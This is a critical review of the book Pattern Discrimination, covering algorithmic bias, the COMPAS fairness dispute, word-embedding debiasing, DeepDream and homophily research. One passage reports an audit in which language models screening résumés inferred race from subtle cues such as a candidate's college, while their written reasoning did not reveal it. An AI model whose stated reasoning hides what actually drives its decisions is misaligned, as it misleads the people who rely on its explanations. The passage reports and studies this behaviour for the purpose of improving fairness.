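# Pattern Discrimination (2018) by Apprich, Chun, Cramer and Steyerl: argument and reception

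## The book's origins and its claim that recognizing patterns means discriminating

*Pattern Discrimination* (2018) is a book of media theory about what happens to people when software sorts data. Its authors, Clemens Apprich, Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, Florian Cramer and Hito Steyerl, write about pattern recognition, the use of computers to find regularities in data and then to classify or predict with them. Phones use it to label the faces in photographs, and courts use it to estimate who will be arrested again. The authors argue that such software also sorts people, and that the sorting carries assumptions about race, gender and class. The book has an introduction and four essays, about 120 small pages in all. The publisher offers a free PDF and an 18-dollar paperback.

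Apprich, a media theorist who was then a visiting professor at Leuphana University of Lüneburg, wrote the introduction and the last essay, on paranoia and the loss of a shared public reality. Chun, who trained in systems design engineering and English literature, holds a research chair in new media at Simon Fraser University. Her essay criticizes the assumption in network science that people seek out others like themselves. Cramer, of the Willem de Kooning Academy in Rotterdam, writes about interpretation and its neglect in data analysis. Steyerl, a filmmaker and artist who taught at the Berlin University of the Arts in 2018, opens the volume with an essay on surveillance and image recognition.

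### From a conference to a book

Apprich, Chun, Cramer and Steyerl were all on the programme of Leuphana University's *Terms of Media* (2015), a conference that Götz Bachmann, Timon Beyes and Chun initiated in Lüneburg that June. Chun and Cramer shared a session called "Subjects", which Apprich moderated, and Steyerl spoke the next day in a session on politics. On the first evening the hosts launched meson press, a publishing cooperative that, according to its *Who we are*, grew out of Leuphana's Hybrid Publishing Lab. A second conference followed at Brown University that October, and the organisers planned from the start to publish a series of books from the two events.

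That series is In Search of Media, a joint venture of meson press and the University of Minnesota Press. Several of its volumes clearly grew out of the conference sessions. The Brown programme, which the media theorist Jussi Parikka posted in *Terms of Media 2* (2015), lists sessions called "Remain", "Organize" and "Communicate", and the series includes *Remain*, *Organize* and *Communication*. No session shares its name with *Pattern Discrimination*, but the book probably grew out of the "Subjects" panel, judging by the line-up. When it appeared, the series editors were Bachmann, Beyes, Mercedes Bunz and Chun, who was also one of the book's authors; meson press' *In Search of Media* now lists Apprich in Bachmann's place. The editors planned to bring together scholars from North America and Europe on a single term, and so to close the ten-year lag that they blamed on slow translation and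 local academic habits.

Apprich had worked at Leuphana University since 2011 and had helped build its Centre for Digital Cultures. In *Ohne eine kritische Reflexion der Digitalisierung laufen wir vorwärts* (2018), a profile the university published a few months before the book appeared, he described a seminar on the critique of artificial intelligence. He said that technology can never be neutral because it always depends on people. He also said that bias once hidden inside the institutions of the mass media is now in program code, where researchers can demonstrate it.

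Catalogues give different publication dates for the book. The imprint page gives 2018. Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, Cramer's employer, lists 30 October 2018, and the bookseller Hive lists 13 November 2018 for the paperback. Under the same ISBN, the bookseller Readings lists 1 January 2019, and the University of Applied Arts Vienna, where Apprich now teaches, lists 1 March 2019. There is only one edition. The 2019 dates are probably there because the paperback reached some markets late, and 2018 is the safer date to cite.

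Sources also differ on whether the book's four contributors are its authors or its editors. The title page lists their names without "edited by", and Apprich's university files the book as a monograph. The media-studies repository mediarep lists all four as editors, and its record for Steyerl's *A Sea of Data* (2018) treats that essay as an article in a collection. Each essay has a single author, so a librarian who catalogues the essays separately needs to list someone as the book's editor.

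### Two senses of "discriminate"

The word "discrimination" in the title has two meanings. In the introduction, Apprich traces "discriminate" to a Latin verb for separating or distinguishing. He dates its political sense to the late nineteenth century, when racist ideology was growing and people began to use the word for prejudicial treatment of individuals based on a social category. He adds that computer scientists kept the older sense and use "pattern discrimination" as a technical term for "the imposition of identity on input data" to filter information from it. He says the book's purpose is to uncover the ties between the technical and ideological uses.

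This is about half right as a description of usage in computer science. The field has long used the word. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a method for telling species of iris apart by the length and width of their petals and sepals, and textbooks still call it linear discriminant analysis. His paper appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*, which would have supported Apprich's case better than the etymology does. Engineers also speak of discriminative models, which estimate the probability of a class given a set of measurements. The full phrase "pattern discrimination" is rarer and belongs at least as much to the study of perception. Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories used it in *Visual Pattern Discrimination* (1962) for people's ability to tell computer-generated textures apart. Computer scientists usually call their field pattern recognition or classification.

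"Imposition of identity" is Apprich's interpretation, not a textbook definition. It fits supervised learning fairly well, because people label examples with terms such as "cat" or "rearrested" and the program learns to reproduce those labels. It fits clustering less well, because the program groups unlabelled records by similarity, although someone still has to choose which measurements to compare and how.

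### The argument and its weak joint

The essays differ greatly in style but share an argument, which starts from the claim that data are not informative until someone applies a filter. Apprich gives the example of a weather forecast. A weather station's instruments produce strings of digits, which become a temperature only when an expert reads them against a scheme such as the Celsius scale. He reads "data", from the Latin, as what is "given", and "to inform" as to put into form.

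The next step in the argument is that applying a filter involves a decision. That decision matters little for thermometer readings but may matter a great deal for records about people. Steyerl, whose essay links the separation of signal from noise to the question of who counts as a citizen, calls pattern recognition "a fundamentally political operation". Cramer gives the more modest example of an address database, whose designer has to decide which answers the gender field will accept. Machine learning also involves such decisions, though a sceptic could object that an automatic procedure sets the millions or billions of numerical weights. People still choose the training examples, the outcome that the program should predict, and the score at which someone acts on the prediction. Those choices are enough to support the argument, even if Apprich overstates how much anyone foresees when he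 calls the act of filtering "deliberate".

Pattern Discrimination also claims that the filters and data in actual use carry social categories, often where no column in the database names them. They do so through proxies, recorded traits that stand in for unrecorded ones. Suppose a bank deletes race from its loan records. If most residents of one postcode are Black, and the bank's staff used to refuse them more often than equally solvent white applicants, then a program that learns to match past decisions will count that postcode against an applicant, and the refusals will continue. Chun argues that this is the normal case and that algorithms need not track race because other categories already contain it. She cites work by Faiyaz Al Zamal and colleagues, who inferred the age and political leanings of Twitter users from the accounts around them, and repeats Susan Brown's remark about how much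 one could infer about somebody's location, class and race from their buying organic bird feed. She also notes that the Chicago police drew up a list of likely killers and victims without using any overtly racial category.

The authors conclude from these steps that pattern recognition is not neutral. The conclusion is sound if "not neutral" means that someone could have chosen otherwise and that the choice affects people. It does not yet amount to a charge of racism, because a machine that sorts bolts also needs filters that people choose. The argument's moral weight depends on the claim about social categories, which is empirical. It has to be shown for each system separately, and it will turn out false for some.

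It is also possible to distinguish between people without wronging them. A health service that invites women over fifty to breast screening sorts people by sex and age, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs men. Philosophers disagree about what makes a distinction wrong. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), holds that it is wrong when it demeans the people on one side of it. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), looks instead to the harm it does them. American employment law took a third approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for better-paid jobs, which shut out Black workers at a much higher rate. The Supreme Court held such requirements unlawful unless they relate to the job, whatever the employer intended. Under this approach, a proxy can make a practice discriminatory even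 if nobody involved holds a prejudiced belief. The double meaning in the book's title does not settle which of these standards a classifier has to fail to count as wrongful discrimination.

*Pattern Discrimination* makes both a stronger and a weaker claim about pattern recognition. According to the back cover, it is "by recognizing patterns in input data" that algorithms create bias and practise racial exclusion. Read literally, this blames pattern recognition itself. Yet the same cover ends with the question of how to filter information out of data without putting racist, sexist and classist beliefs back in, which makes sense only if such filtering is possible. On the last page of his closing essay, Apprich clearly takes the weaker view. He grants that pattern discrimination is "an essential part of human, but also nonhuman, cognition" and says the issue is how far the patterns themselves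 rest on racist, sexist and classist beliefs. A page earlier, he even welcomes, as a first remedy, the filters that Twitter and Instagram had introduced against abusive posts. The weaker claim is the one worth testing, since the stronger one would condemn all pattern recognition, including the screening programme and the spam filter.

### The test case: COMPAS

Cramer and Chun both cite as evidence COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The American company Northpointe built it from 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others from criminal records. It rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and judges in several states have seen the ratings when setting bail or sentencing. Race is not among the questions, but some are plausible proxies for it, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

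Julia Angwin and colleagues at the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined the score in *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the ratings of over 7,000 defendants whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Cramer quotes their main results that only 20 percent of the people rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so, and that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In Chun's summary, the software "was biased against racial minorities".

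Neither passage addresses Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), in which William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that ProPublica had asked the wrong question. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so should want to know whether the score means the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own data show that the scores came close to meeting that standard.

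| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rearrested, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Medium or high score, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe relied on the second row and ProPublica on the last two. Both sides had their arithmetic right, and Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that could be in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). She showed that four quantities are tied together in any group:

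FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

The formula follows from simple counting. Take 1,000 people with p = 0.5, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. The score flags 350 of the 500 who reoffend. Those 350 must be 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags about 583 people, 233 of them wrongly. That is 47 percent of the 500 non-reoffenders. Now take 1,000 people with p = 0.3 and keep the other two figures the same. The score flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 350 people in all, so it wrongly flags 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or 20 percent. Non-reoffenders in the first group are more than twice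 as likely to be wrongly flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

So if base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, no score can have equal PPV and equal error rates of both kinds. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Mathematics alone can't determine which equality to give up, so somebody has to choose. This strongly supports the book's claim that a filter embodies a decision, more so than anything Cramer and Chun offer.

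It also complicates the claim that unequal results reveal social prejudice in the filter. Even if a score's designers held no racist beliefs and its flags were equally reliable for everyone, it would still produce a gap like the one ProPublica found wherever base rates differed. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar gap in human predictions in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They gave volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants that omitted race. The volunteers' pooled guesses were about as accurate as COMPAS, and they wrongly flagged 37 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 27 percent of the white ones. A formula that used only age and number of prior convictions also matched COMPAS. The disparity therefore does not depend on a machine or a secret algorithm, which fits Apprich's concession about human cognition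 much better than it fits the back cover.

A defender of the book has a good answer, which is that the base rate, p, may be wrong. The Broward data record arrests, while the score is meant to predict crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, p is too high for that group, and so every figure calculated from it is wrong too. There is reason to think this happens for at least some offences. The American Civil Liberties Union's *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (2013) found that Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups used it at similar rates. Arrest records alone cannot show how much of the 12-point difference in Broward comes from policing and how much from offending. The charge that the COMPAS data carry racial categories is plausible but unproven, and ProPublica's error rates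 do not prove it.

### Audits of language models

The easiest way to avoid the problem of base rates is to run an experiment. Researchers can send a program the same application under different names instead of comparing real people, who differ in many ways. Any gap in the results must then come from the name. Employers have begun to screen job applicants with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two audits from 2025 tested these models this way.

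In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, randomly assigning names that signalled sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. The authors estimate that, at a typical cut-off, these differences change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The lower scores for Black men fit the old pattern that the book would lead one to expect, but the higher scores for women reverse it.

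Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks got a different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They added details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several open ones, then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. All of these models have since been superseded, and the two audits disagree about Black men, so they can't establish which groups models generally favour. The second audit does count against the back cover's statement that algorithmic identity politics reinstates "old forms of social segregation", since the groups it found to be disfavoured were white people and men.

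On proxies, though, Karvonen and Marks's findings support Chun. The models inferred race from cues as slight as the college on a résumé and changed their decisions accordingly, but their written reasoning showed no sign of it. Telling a model not to discriminate did little once the realistic details were added. Finding and neutralising the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex brought the gaps below 2.5 percent in every test and left general performance largely intact.

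## Steyerl and Cramer on who decides what counts as information

Steyerl and Cramer both write about people who have more data than they can read. Steyerl asks who gets to dismiss some of it as noise, while Cramer asks who interprets the rest and why analysts so rarely admit that they are interpreting.

### Signal, noise and dirty data

Steyerl's essay reworks one that she published in the art magazine *e-flux journal* in April 2016. The original opened with a picture from the files that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, a frame of scrambled video that shows only noise. For the book, she replaced it with the philosopher Louis Althusser's image of a policeman shouting "Hey you!" in the street, and added a long passage on the singer George Michael. She called the result a "forked version", after the programmers' word for a copy of a program that someone develops in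 a new direction.

Both versions quote an NSA analyst who complained on the agency's internal website in December 2011 that the staff were drowning in a sea of data with "not a drop of information". The book credits this to a *Spiegel* interview with Julian Assange, while the magazine version cites the original column. The agency could intercept far more than anyone could read, so it needed software to find the patterns that mattered. Steyerl argues that somebody first has to define what matters.

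Steyerl retells a story from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière in which people in ancient Greece heard the sounds of wealthy local men as speech and those of women, children, slaves and foreigners as noise. This worked like a spam filter that decided who was a citizen. She concludes that separating signal from noise is still political today, because it sorts people into those who count and those who do not.

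Steyerl calls the story a fable, and its comparison with the NSA breaks down. A Greek slave whose speech counted as noise had no voice in the city, but someone whose phone calls count as noise at the NSA escapes its attention. The people in danger are the ones it picks out as signal. Steyerl writes about being overlooked and being targeted as though they were the same injury, but they call for opposite remedies. A refugee whom a welfare office fails to register needs the office to record her, while a journalist flagged by a surveillance program needs it to stop.

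Steyerl's main example of a bad filter comes from a luxury hotel chain. Analysts from the consulting firm Booz Allen found that teenagers from a rich Middle Eastern country were among the chain's frequent guests. They thought this was impossible and dismissed the records as "dirty data", meaning wrong or unusable records, but the records turned out to be right. Steyerl blames a view of the world in which "brown teenagers" may be poor or dead but not rich. In the passage she quotes, however, the analyst remarks only that the guests were 17, and one might doubt that 17-year-olds of any origin were regulars at luxury hotels. Her racial reading is possible, but the story doesn't establish it. The story does show that analysts who discard whatever they find improbable will end up with data that confirm their expectations.

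Steyerl also counts deliberate lies as dirty data. She cites a survey of more than 2,400 British consumers in which 60 percent said they intentionally gave wrong personal details online, and she reads this as a refusal to be counted. She then adds clerical errors. After his mother had a stroke, the anthropologist David Graeber applied on her behalf for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. He spent over a month dealing with the consequences because two clerks had misspelled his name as "Daid" and "Grueber", and his mother died before the programme accepted her. Steyerl concludes that dirty data are "simply real data". This goes too far, since Graeber's records were wrong and his family needed them corrected.

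The magazine version has a better example, which the book mentions only in passing. The NSA's SKYNET program looked for terrorists in Pakistan by analysing mobile phone records. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that the agency had very few known terrorists to train the program on, and that its accuracy figures would be worthless if it tested the program on the same records it had used for training. SKYNET rated the head of the local Al Jazeera office, who travelled a lot for work, as the greatest threat. Steyerl adds that outsiders do not know how the agency used the results.

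### DeepDream and corporate animism

Steyerl calls seeing meaningful patterns in random material apophenia. Her main example in machines is DeepDream, a Google experiment that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described in *Inceptionism* (2015). They began with an image-recognition network, a program made of 10 to 30 layers of simple units. To train such a network, engineers show it millions of labelled pictures and adjust its weights until it sorts them correctly. The early layers come to respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes like a leaf or a door, and the last ones to whole objects.

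DeepDream reverses the procedure. The engineers keep the weights fixed and change the picture:

x ← x + η · ∂A/∂x

Here x is the picture, A is the strength of a chosen layer's response to it, and η is a small step size. The program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would strengthen the response, makes those changes, and feeds the new picture back in. If part of a cloud looks a little like a bird, it looks more like one after the first pass, so the response is stronger on the next pass. After many passes, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

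Steyerl merges two experiments when she says that engineers looped the filters on "sheer random noise" until animals and lidless eyes emerged. The hybrid animals appeared when the engineers applied a network trained mostly on animal pictures to clouds and other photographs. When they started from pure noise, they used a network trained on pictures of places, and the results look like fantastic architecture.

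Steyerl draws her idea of corporate animism from the animal pictures. It describes a world in which commercial image recognition makes commodities appear as creatures that watch their users. One of her illustrations is a plate of spaghetti and meatballs covered in eyes. She imagines cars, yachts and art collections gazing gloomily at their owners and preparing to inform on them. This works as satire, since phones and cars do send data about the people who use them, but it is a weak explanation of the eyes, which appear because the training pictures were full of animals.

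She also claims that DeepDream reveals the "hardwired ideologies" of computer vision. It can reveal accidents of training. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training images had a weightlifter holding it. But the engineers designed DeepDream to exaggerate. It shows some of what a network has learned, but not how the network normally classifies a photograph, which it does in a single pass without altering the image.

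Later research strengthens this objection. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined feature visualization, a technique closely related to DeepDream in which a program alters a picture until it strongly activates one chosen unit in a network. They found that networks process such pictures largely along different paths from ordinary photographs. They also built a network whose units produced arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, when visualized, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than half a percentage point.

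A note in the magazine version cites better evidence of machine apophenia. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had found abstract shapes that networks confidently labelled as penguins, guitars and baseballs. The researchers had to search for those shapes, but the labels were the networks' normal output.

Steyerl thinks apophenia can be useful too. Vera Tollmann reported for the Berlin festival transmediale on a talk in which Steyerl showed the audience random dots, then the sea, and called the image an "instrument for active misrecognition". In the book, her example is the constellations. People who saw a crab in the stars could follow movements in the sky, and so eventually make calendars and plan their farming. She insists that this worked only because they later stopped believing in the crab. Data analysts could likewise treat a pattern as a hypothesis until someone has checked it,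 as someone did with the hotel guests.

Her other example is George Michael, whom a plain-clothes policeman arrested in a Beverly Hills toilet after encouraging him to commit a "lewd" act. In the video for his song "Outside", Michael turned the toilet into a dance floor and the police into gay bikers. Steyerl calls this "defiant apophenia", because he had mistaken a policeman for a lover and then stood by his version. The example hardly fits her own definition of apophenia, which requires random material, because by her account the officer sent the signal on purpose.

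### Hermeneutics against analytics

Cramer calls the work of Steyerl's analysts hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, which began with scripture and later extended to texts of every kind. He contrasts it with analytics, the automated statistical processing of data to guide decisions. He argues that analytics goes straight from syntax (the arrangement of signs) to pragmatics (what people do with them), skipping semantics (what they mean).

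He takes his grimmest example from a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallee. One night in 1979, police in Étampes, near Paris, looked up a car in a national database, which listed it as stolen. Officers stopped the car, and one of them shot a young man inside it in the face. A thief had taken the car in 1976, but the insurer had recovered and sold it, and the driver had bought it legally ten days before the shooting. The police acted on the theft record without anyone asking what it still meant after three years.

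Cramer argues that interpretation remains, unacknowledged, in decisions about what to record and how. Film manufacturers, for instance, had to decide which skin tones their stock should reproduce well, and Kodak's choice left Black actors' faces underexposed.

Cramer's model case is Emmett Williams's *Counting Songs*, which artists of the avant-garde movement Fluxus performed in 1962 by counting the people in the audience one by one. They wanted an exact headcount because they suspected, correctly, that the festival venues were cheating them out of ticket money. Cramer treats the piece as a small data-mining program, with Williams as the programmer and the audience as the data. Its weakness is that Williams fixed in advance what it could register, so a machine performing it, he writes, would go on counting people while drones shot them dead.

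Cramer connects this with the positivism dispute, a 1960s quarrel in German-speaking sociology. Karl Popper argued that the social sciences should use the same problem-solving method as the natural sciences. His opponents in the Frankfurt School, a group of Marxist-influenced social theorists, defended interpretation. One of them, Jürgen Habermas, objected that empirical methods allow only the kind of experience "which they themselves define". Cramer follows Habermas and concludes that bias lies in "the setup as such", and not only in skewed data.

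Cramer also reports, fairly, that Popper thought knowledge begins with problems rather than with collecting data. The *Counting Songs* fit Popper's view better than Habermas's. The artists had a problem, chose a count that would settle it, and knew what the answer meant. The method fails only in the cases Cramer imagines, where nobody remembers what the count was for.

### The word-analogy study and its sequels

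Cramer's claim about the setup can be tested on a study he knew through *MIT Technology Review*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a word embedding trained on news articles, which completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A word embedding represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors capture some relations between words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". The same arithmetic leads from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

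Cramer is scornful that anyone would propose, "in all seriousness", an algorithm to correct this. The correction worked as follows. The researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and found the direction, g, along which the pairs mainly differ. From the vector w of each word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

They then rescaled the result and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. Before the correction, most crowd workers rated 19 percent of the program's top 150 she–he analogies as stereotyped. Afterwards the figure was 6 percent, and scores on standard language tests barely changed.

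Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words ought to be neutral. They listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated all other words as neutral. This is interpretation in Cramer's sense. But they say that the choice is subjective and should ideally depend on the application, so his complaint that analysts disclaim their interpretations is unfair to them.

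He was right to doubt the correction, which removed the one kind of bias its designers measured but left most of the rest in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups still matched the old associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

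In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the standard code for analogies forbids any word in the question from being the answer, so it could never produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". When they lifted the ban, the answer to the famous question "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" became "computer programmer". This is the best support for Cramer's claim that bias lies in the setup, though he can't have expected it, because here the setup exaggerated the sexism he was citing.

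The result does not show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the ban, the program also tends to answer "king" where it should answer "queen", and its score on a standard analogy test falls from 74 to 21 percent. Nissim and colleagues accept that other tests find human biases in embeddings, but conclude that analogies are the wrong way to look for them. Critics of biased software also interpret their data. Nissim and colleagues describe one team that accidentally ran its query about race and crime backwards and still reported finding the expected prejudice.

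The choice of test matters just as much for chatbots. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found little or no bias in GPT-4 on standard tests. Yet when they asked it to put "black" or "white" beside each of 16 words, it put "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. The seven other models they tested, in 2023 and 2024, varied widely but also favoured stereotypes on average. Developers have since replaced all eight models.

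In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied where such leanings arise in a newer model, OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They had each version write about a worker whose gender they left open. After a first round of further training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the original version. They were 2.77 times the original after a second round and 3.14 times after a third. In the example conversations for the first round, the surplus of female over male words was only 7.7 percent, too small to explain the shift. Counting words in that data would not have predicted the model's behaviour, which fits Cramer's view. The cause could still be other data, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that the developers used in the second round.

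### The crapularity and its forecasts

Cramer reasons that if machines cannot interpret the world, people will have to simplify it for them. He calls the result "crapularity", a word the technology anthropologist Justin Pickard adapted in 2011 from "singularity", the predicted time when artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Cramer uses it for a world run by badly working automated systems piled on one another.

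Cramer begins with a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which, he writes, a Tesla on autopilot mistook a white truck for a street sign. He does not think better pattern recognition is the long-term solution. The authorities could instead have all cars painted in set colours with barcodes on every side, put QR codes on road signs and straighten the motorways. Owners could rebuild homes, offices and hotels so that robots could clean them, which he calls "a much more realistic scenario" than waiting for breakthroughs in computer vision. Education would shrink to automated courses and computerized tests, and people would live by scores like those China had announced. He adds that none of this would require further research on machine cognition.

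Cramer was wrong about the roads. By 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars with human drivers and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Cramer's forecast did come true in one unexpected way, because Waymo maps streets in fine detail before it opens a service, which makes the city machine-readable in a database without changing the signs.

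Cramer was wrong about language too. He wrote that figures of speech and ambiguity "mark the limits of what computer algorithms can analyze", and he thought no program could sensibly tell whether italics in a printed text mark a title or emphasis. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 understood ironic remarks better than their human participants. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2024), Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak had GPT-4 explain unfamiliar metaphors from Serbian poetry. Judges who did not know a machine was involved rated its explanations above those of college students. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and routinely handle irony, new metaphors and italics.

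Cramer could reply that a language model still only applies what he calls "the statistical norm". But he expected this to produce poor answers, and the answers are now usually good.

His warning about maintenance has held up much better. He wrote of systems that pile up on top of each other and keep running after everyone who understood them has gone. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security software CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Some were waiting for remote staff to work through a backlog of requests, and the company suspended its service.

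Cramer's point about hidden choices also still holds. Even if a model could interpret irony perfectly, people would still have to decide whose messages the police should read, and better software can make it easier to forget that people made that choice.

### Two views of the singularity

Steyerl calls the singularity a "pet myth" of California's technology industry. She writes that the real singularity is the markets, which people treat as a superhuman intelligence that nobody may question. Cramer agrees and traces the idea back to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which supposedly turns many people's selfish and stupid decisions into an intelligent system.

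However, Steyerl objects to the authority that people grant the markets, whereas Cramer objects mainly to the quality of AI systems. Her complaint would stand even if markets worked well. He says that because intelligence has no settled definition, one could claim that the singularity arrived with the pocket calculator, and that later systems are so crude that society has to dumb itself down to suit them. Progress in AI therefore weakens his argument but not hers. It may even strengthen hers, because people defer more readily to a system that is usually right. Both redefine the singularity as something that already exists, so neither gives a reason to think that the original prediction is false.

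## Chun and Apprich on sorting people by likeness and losing a shared reality

Steyerl and Cramer write about data that somebody has to sift. In the book's last two essays, Chun and Apprich write about the groups that this sifting puts people into. Chun argues that network scientists turned segregation into a law of friendship and that software now spreads it. Apprich argues that people in separate groups lose a shared reality and become paranoid as they try to replace it.

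### Where homophily came from

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. Sociologists distinguish status homophily, which is based on traits such as race, sex or occupation, from value homophily, which is based on shared attitudes. They also distinguish baseline homophily, the level expected by chance, from inbreeding homophily, the amount above it. In a school where 80 percent of the pupils are white, a white pupil who chose friends at random would have about 80 percent white friends. If the real figure is 95 percent, the extra 15 percentage points are inbreeding homophily. The measure includes anything that raises the figure, such as a headteacher putting Black and white pupils in separate classes, even though the name suggests a preference.

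Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in *Friendship as Social Process* (1954), a study of two American housing projects. "Craftown" housed about 700 white families in New Jersey, and "Hilltown" about 800 Black and white families in western Pennsylvania. Lazarsfeld and Merton asked when likeness leads to friendship and when difference does, because they thought it misleading to ask whether birds of a feather flock together.

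Close friends in Hilltown were nearly always of the same race. To find out whether shared values explained this, Lazarsfeld and Merton divided the white residents into three groups. "Liberals" favoured mixed housing and thought the races got along there, "illiberals" disagreed on both points, and "ambivalents" opposed mixed housing but admitted that it worked in Hilltown. Liberals chose other liberals as close friends 43 percent more often than chance would predict, and illiberals chose other illiberals 30 percent more often.

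In *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (2021), Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan went back to Merton's papers and found that the second figure was based on few friendships. Illiberals had 12 friendships with each other, compared with the 9 predicted by chance. If friendships formed at random, a count of 12 or more would occur about one time in five. Merton and his colleagues Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda had admitted in an unpublished report that such numbers were too small for reliable estimates, but the 1954 essay gave only percentages.

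Lazarsfeld and Merton also left out the Black residents' answers, saying that too few of those with friends in Hilltown were illiberal or ambivalent. Chun's 2018 essay says that the researchers classed all the Black residents as liberal, but Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) put the figure at 88 percent in *Homophily*, a project Chun also worked on. Albrecht and colleagues point out that some of the friendship counts among Black residents were larger than the white counts that Lazarsfeld and Merton kept.

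The omission affects the conclusion because most Black residents and a third of the white ones held the same liberal view of mixed housing, yet they almost never named each other as close friends. Shared values therefore cannot explain why so few close friendships crossed racial lines. A better explanation is that the housing authority put Black and white families in separate buildings, and the women who supplied most of the friendship data had met most of their friends as neighbours. In *The Space between Us*, Chun also quotes a footnote in which Lazarsfeld and Merton report "numerous personal relations across race lines" that fell short of close friendship.

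Albrecht and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that indifference held the housing project together. They count 77 percent of residents as indifferent to living alongside the other race, but that figure combines people who had never thought about it with people who found it "tolerable". The cards recording who befriended whom are lost, so Albrecht and colleagues assigned friendships at random to draw their network diagrams. The diagrams can therefore illustrate their idea but are not evidence for it.

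### From finding to axiom

In a 1949 draft, Merton, West and Jahoda wrote that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and results from social forces. By June 2019, Kurgan and colleagues had counted 1,777 academic papers on the subject, many of them in computer science. Chun argues that these caveats disappeared as research on homophily grew.

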